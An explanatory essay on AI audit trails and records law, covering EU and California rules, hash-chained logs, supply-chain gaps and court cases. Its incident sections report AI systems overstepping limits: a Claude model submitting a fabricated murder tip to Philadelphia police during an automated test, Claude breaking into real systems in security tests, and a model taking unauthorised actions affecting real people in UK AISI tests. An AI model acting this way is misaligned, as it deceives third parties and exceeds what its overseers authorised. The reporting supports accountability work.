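The logging duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as lifts. Even then, they would probably not cover the housing office's chatbot, which answers questions and doesn't decide anyone's entitlement.

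Article 50 requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and the amendments gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The mark has to show that the content is artificial but doesn't have to identify who requested it.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In the European Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and list the websites that supplied the most scraped content, normally the top 10 per cent. A newspaper could learn from the summary that a developer had scraped its site, but not whether a particular article was in the data. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

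California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) took effect in August 2026 and applies to providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free detection tool, which may not reveal personal information about whoever made the file. The law doesn't cover text. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find in files and may not knowingly remove it. That should reduce the loss of provenance data that Indicator and others found when they uploaded test files.

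A second California law, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, when the data was collected, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material.

| Duty | Who keeps or publishes the record | Who may see it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU logs for high-risk systems | Provider and deployer | Regulators, on request | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
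| EU marking of synthetic content | Provider | Anyone with a suitable detector | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU training-data summary | Model developer | The public | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California hidden disclosure | Provider | Anyone who uses the provider's tool | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
| California training-data summary | Developer | The public | None specified in AB 2013 |

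A large company faces whichever of the two EU figures is higher.

None of these laws would entitle the tenant to see the log behind the chatbot's reply. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. But the deployer writes the explanation, and the recipient has no matching right to check it against the log.

### Adding names to the log

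A complete technical log can still omit who allowed the system to run. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single record that links technical events to human decisions.

In one example, a bank's chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its advice, then learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended mortgage was unsuitable. The bank's investigators need to know which version of the model was running, which instructions it had, and who had approved that combination. In many companies, this information is spread across software for tracking experiments, configuration files and email threads.

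In the proposed design, small programs called emitters report technical events as they happen, such as the start of fine-tuning, a test result or a change to the chatbot's instructions. People add three other kinds of entry: approvals, which authorise something; risk waivers, which allow an exception to the usual controls; and attestations, which state that something is true, such as that the data has a valid licence. Each human entry includes the decision's owner, the reason or statement, any conditions, and the identifiers of the model, dataset or deployment it applies to. An investigator can search for one identifier and see the technical and human entries in order.

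For the housing office, part of the trail might look like this:

| Entry | Event | Source | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approval | Web manager | Chatbot may search the housing pages if staff review them every six months |
| 2 | Evaluation | Testing software | 96 of 100 sample questions answered correctly |
| 3 | Approval | Head of tenant services | Chatbot may answer the public's questions about rent |
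| 4 | Risk waiver | Head of tenant services | Page review postponed by three months because of staff shortages |
| 5 | Reply | Chatbot software | Time, model version and hash of the reply |

An ordinary log would contain entries 2 and 5. A tribunal would find entry 4 most useful, because it identifies a person who let the chatbot continue despite knowing that nobody had reviewed the pages.

The design uses a hash chain to expose later changes. Each entry eᵢ gets a hash computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash:

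hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

If somebody deletes or rewords the waiver, an auditor who recomputes the hashes will find that they no longer match the stored ones.

But an office that controls the whole file could change entry 4 and recompute every hash from that point on, and the new chain would pass the check. It could also delete entries from the end, since what remained would still be a valid chain. To prevent this, somebody outside the office needs a copy of a recent hash. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding digital signatures, lodging hashes with an outside timestamping service, or having a neutral party run the ledger for several organisations. None of these would reveal a waiver that the head of tenant services gave by phone and nobody entered.

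A regulator could also use the trail to enforce rules. For example, it could require an approval to be recorded before any entry that puts a model into service, and software could check for violations automatically.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version to show that the software is practical, and it needs only a few extra lines of code in a common training program. They leave to later studies the questions of whether auditors would use the records and whether keeping them changes anyone's behaviour. They also caution that the records show the order of events but not whether one caused another. If complaints rise after a change to the chatbot's instructions, somebody still has to investigate whether the change caused them.

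### Where the trail breaks between companies

The housing office could keep perfect records and still know little about the model it bought. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured how much outside software goes into an AI system. They assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects, covering the work from data collection to serving a finished model. These projects have 4,664 direct dependencies on other software. Tracing those dependencies to the end leads to 11,508 packages, and the whole collection contains about 392 million lines of code.

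Software companies can already sign a statement of how they built a program, but Cesarano and Monperrus argue that this doesn't work well for AI. An outsider can sometimes rebuild an ordinary program from its source code and get an identical file, but two training runs rarely produce the same model. A matching hash therefore confirms that the recipient has the file the developer released, but not that the developer produced it as described.

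AI systems also have dependencies that no software tracks. In retrieval-augmented generation, for instance, one model converts each passage into a list of numbers, and the search index stores those lists. If someone replaces that model without rebuilding the index, searches may return worse passages with no error message. An investigator would then see a poor answer and two components that each appeared to work.

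Other breaks come from suppliers. A data vendor can change how it cleans its data without telling customers. An investigator can then reconstruct the old version only if the customer recorded the state of the data when collecting it. A company that sells access to a model can also change the model. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a well-known test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent over three months. Customers had no public list of changes and no way to return to the earlier version.

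Scattered or missing records cause the most harm when somebody needs to withdraw data. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples. Developers had used the dataset to train Stable Diffusion and many other image generators, but nobody could list them all. A database can work out which results depend on a deleted row, but the records needed to identify these models belonged to many organisations, if they existed.

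Ojewale and colleagues propose that each company publish signed pointers to entries in its private log. A pointer might contain an entry number, the model's version and the hash of the model file. The housing office's contractor could include the developer's pointer in its own trail, and a court that later obtained the full entry could confirm that it was the one the developer had signed. But a pointer doesn't give the court, the contractor or the tenant any right to obtain the entry. Pointers also don't help with suppliers who don't take part.

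### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the site didn't contain a description of the killer.

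After the incident, the police had the tip, with the name and contact fields blank, and a notification email in a spam folder. Neither indicated that an AI had written the tip. Anthropic had the test transcript, which showed what had happened, but no one there read it until 28 September. The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model had submitted the tip.

The records also show what the model had permission to do. Anthropic's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything "destructive", but did not ban submitting forms. An audit trail like the one Ojewale and colleagues propose would add the name of whoever approved those instructions for use on live websites.

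Anthropic and the police disagree about the delay. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it told the police "as soon as our technical review was complete". The police called the delay in finding and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They pointed out that Anthropic found the tip and shut down the test on 28 September, nine days before it contacted them.

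Anthropic and the police also differ on how serious the false tip was. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact, and that the model appears to have been producing example content for its task. The police agreed that their safeguards had limited the damage, since nobody had passed the tip to investigators. But they said this did not make it less serious for an AI system to present an invention as a witness's knowledge of a murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police were unaware of the tip until Anthropic contacted them.

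That last fact limits what any legal power to demand records could have achieved. The police could have asked Anthropic for the transcript, or asked a court to order its release, but for 81 days they had no reason to do either. The marking rules would not have helped much either. California's rule covers only images, video and audio. The EU's covers text, but a mark in the wording of a three-sentence message would be hard to detect, and someone would have had to test the message for it.

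Another Californian law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law defines these incidents in terms of dangers such as death or injury from loss of control of a model, so a false tip that harmed nobody would not qualify.

Having the transcripts didn't ensure that Anthropic would find every incident quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The company reported three incidents in July. In August, while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, staff noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts,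 had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found no other case as severe. METR's involvement therefore helped to uncover the fourth incident, although METR had access to the transcripts because Anthropic had agreed to share them.

Anthropic chose most of the steps that followed. It briefed the White House, notified each government agency involved in its report, and said it was changing its training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access in all its internal evaluations. The police could question the company and criticise it publicly, but they could not themselves penalise it for a late warning. Anthropic also decided how much to tell the public. It left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their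 systems.

The outcome was different when an outside body held the records. The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation, ran its own tests of Claude Mythos 5 and found that the model had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute published a report on 4 August. Anthropic, which did not control that report, responded in October with *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

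### A disputed discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had found an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses. It resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. About 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, then said the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, CNN).

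Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to a New York Times story published in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

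There are at least four possible explanations for the match, and each would require different records to test:

| Possible explanation | Record that would test it | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude learned the finding from the team's conversations | The training data for the models used | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's biologists saw the conversations | Logs of staff access to users' data | Anthropic |
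| Anthropic's biologists steered the agents towards the pattern | The agents' instructions and transcripts | Anthropic |
| Both groups found the pattern independently | Dated notes and search histories | Both |

Anthropic's reply addresses the first two explanations, but outsiders can't verify it without the company's records. It doesn't address the third, which Mestre favours. If the transcripts showed that a biologist had told the agents where to look, Claude would deserve less credit, even if nobody had seen the Copenhagen work. The transcripts might also show the agents reaching the pattern step by step from public DNA data, which would support Anthropic's account. Even then, Claude could have learned the finding in training and used it without mentioning it, and influence estimates are too unreliable to rule that out.

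The Copenhagen team can produce its own conversations and drafts, which would show what it had told Claude and when, but not what happened to the information afterwards. Under European data protection law, its members could request the personal data Anthropic holds about them, though this would not include the biology agents' transcripts. A court could order the company to disclose more if somebody sued. Copyright would be a weak basis for a suit, because it protects the wording of a paper and not the discovery it describes. A journal could require the transcripts before publishing, but Anthropic had already announced its result without going through a journal.

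So far the dispute has produced two incompatible accounts of who deserves credit, and no forum has had both sets of records. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) presents it mainly as a question of priority. Priority, at least, would be easy to settle in future cases if research teams published the hash of a draft before showing the draft to a chatbot. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but a team could later release the draft to prove that it existed when the hash was published.

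### Cases in which records affected the result

The clearest court example is a lawsuit over a 2019 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla using the company's Autopilot software drove through a junction, killing Naibel Benavides and injuring her boyfriend. Tesla said it could not find data that the car had recorded around the time of the crash. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a hacker working for the victims' side had recovered it from the car's computer. The data became an important part of their case, and a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The jurors might have blamed Tesla anyway, but without the data they would have had much less evidence of what the software had detected. The victims' lawyers could get the data only because a copy had survived in the wrecked car, which was outside Tesla's control.

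Records of training data also mattered in the authors' lawsuit against Anthropic, where the central issue was how the company had obtained its copies of their books. The records affected who was paid from the $1.5 billion settlement. Judge William Alsup allowed a class action over two pirate libraries that came with catalogues, but not over Books3, whose files were harder to match with particular works and their owners. The settlement paid about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Authors whose work appeared only in Books3 received nothing, even though Anthropic had downloaded that collection too.

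People have also won cases without any logs. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement discounts, and it wrongly said that customers could apply for one after their trip. When the airline refused to pay, Moffatt took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia with a screenshot of the reply. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. It didn't need to know which model had written the reply or where the mistake had come from, because the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

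Moffatt's case was simple because the customer had received the false statement directly, knew who had made it, and kept a copy. Benavides's relatives could not have taken a screenshot of what the car's software detected, and the authors could not have learned from a chatbot's replies which pirate library had supplied their books. Both claims depended on events inside a company's systems, and the lawyers needed records to prove them.

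### Privacy, secrecy and small organisations

A log of a chatbot's replies also records what people asked it, which can include questions about illnesses, debts and family disputes. When a court demands these logs as evidence, it can affect people who have nothing to do with the case. In the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. The order to keep new conversations lasted until September. The court later required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, so that the newspapers suing it could look for copies of their articles. OpenAI objected that almost all of the conversations were irrelevant, but the newspapers could hardly measure how often ChatGPT reproduced their work without a large sample of real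 conversations.

Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording hashes and redacted summaries where possible, and keeping the full text under stricter controls. This protects people better but makes the record less useful. An investigator can hash the tenant's saved copy of the chatbot's exact reply to confirm that it matches the log, but can't recover a lost reply from its hash. A plain hash also does little to hide a short reply, because anyone with the log could hash "30 days", "60 days" and other likely answers and look for a match. To prevent this, the office would need to combine each reply with a secret random value before hashing it. Ojewale and colleagues add that audit logs can be used to watch employees, so access to them should also be logged.

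Companies object that detailed records of training data would reveal trade secrets. In December 2025, xAI sued to block California's AB 2013 on this ground, among others. A federal judge declined in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. The laws already allow for considerable secrecy. The EU's template requires developers to list websites but not documents, and California's law requires only a high-level summary. A regulator or court-appointed expert could examine the full record in confidence, as courts already do with other commercial secrets. Competitors would not see the record, but the public would have to rely on the examiner's report.

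The burden on small organisations is harder to remove. A large bank has compliance staff who can record approvals and waivers, while a tenants' association that buys a chatbot may have one part-time employee. The EU reduces this burden by requiring deployers to keep only the logs under their control, and by asking small developers for a shorter list of scraped websites. But if the supplier controls the logs, the association will need the supplier's cooperation when someone complains. The contract could give the association a right to those logs, if it is a big enough customer for the supplier to agree.

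The Air Canada case shows that a forum can act without records. When an organisation's own website gives a wrong answer, making the organisation liable costs less than logging every conversation and doesn't expose anyone's questions. Records are easier to justify when the affected person can't see what the system did, as in the Tesla case, or doesn't know that an AI was involved, as in Philadelphia. A duty on Anthropic to read its transcripts promptly and warn the Philadelphia police within a few days would have helped them more than any right to request a transcript they had never heard of.
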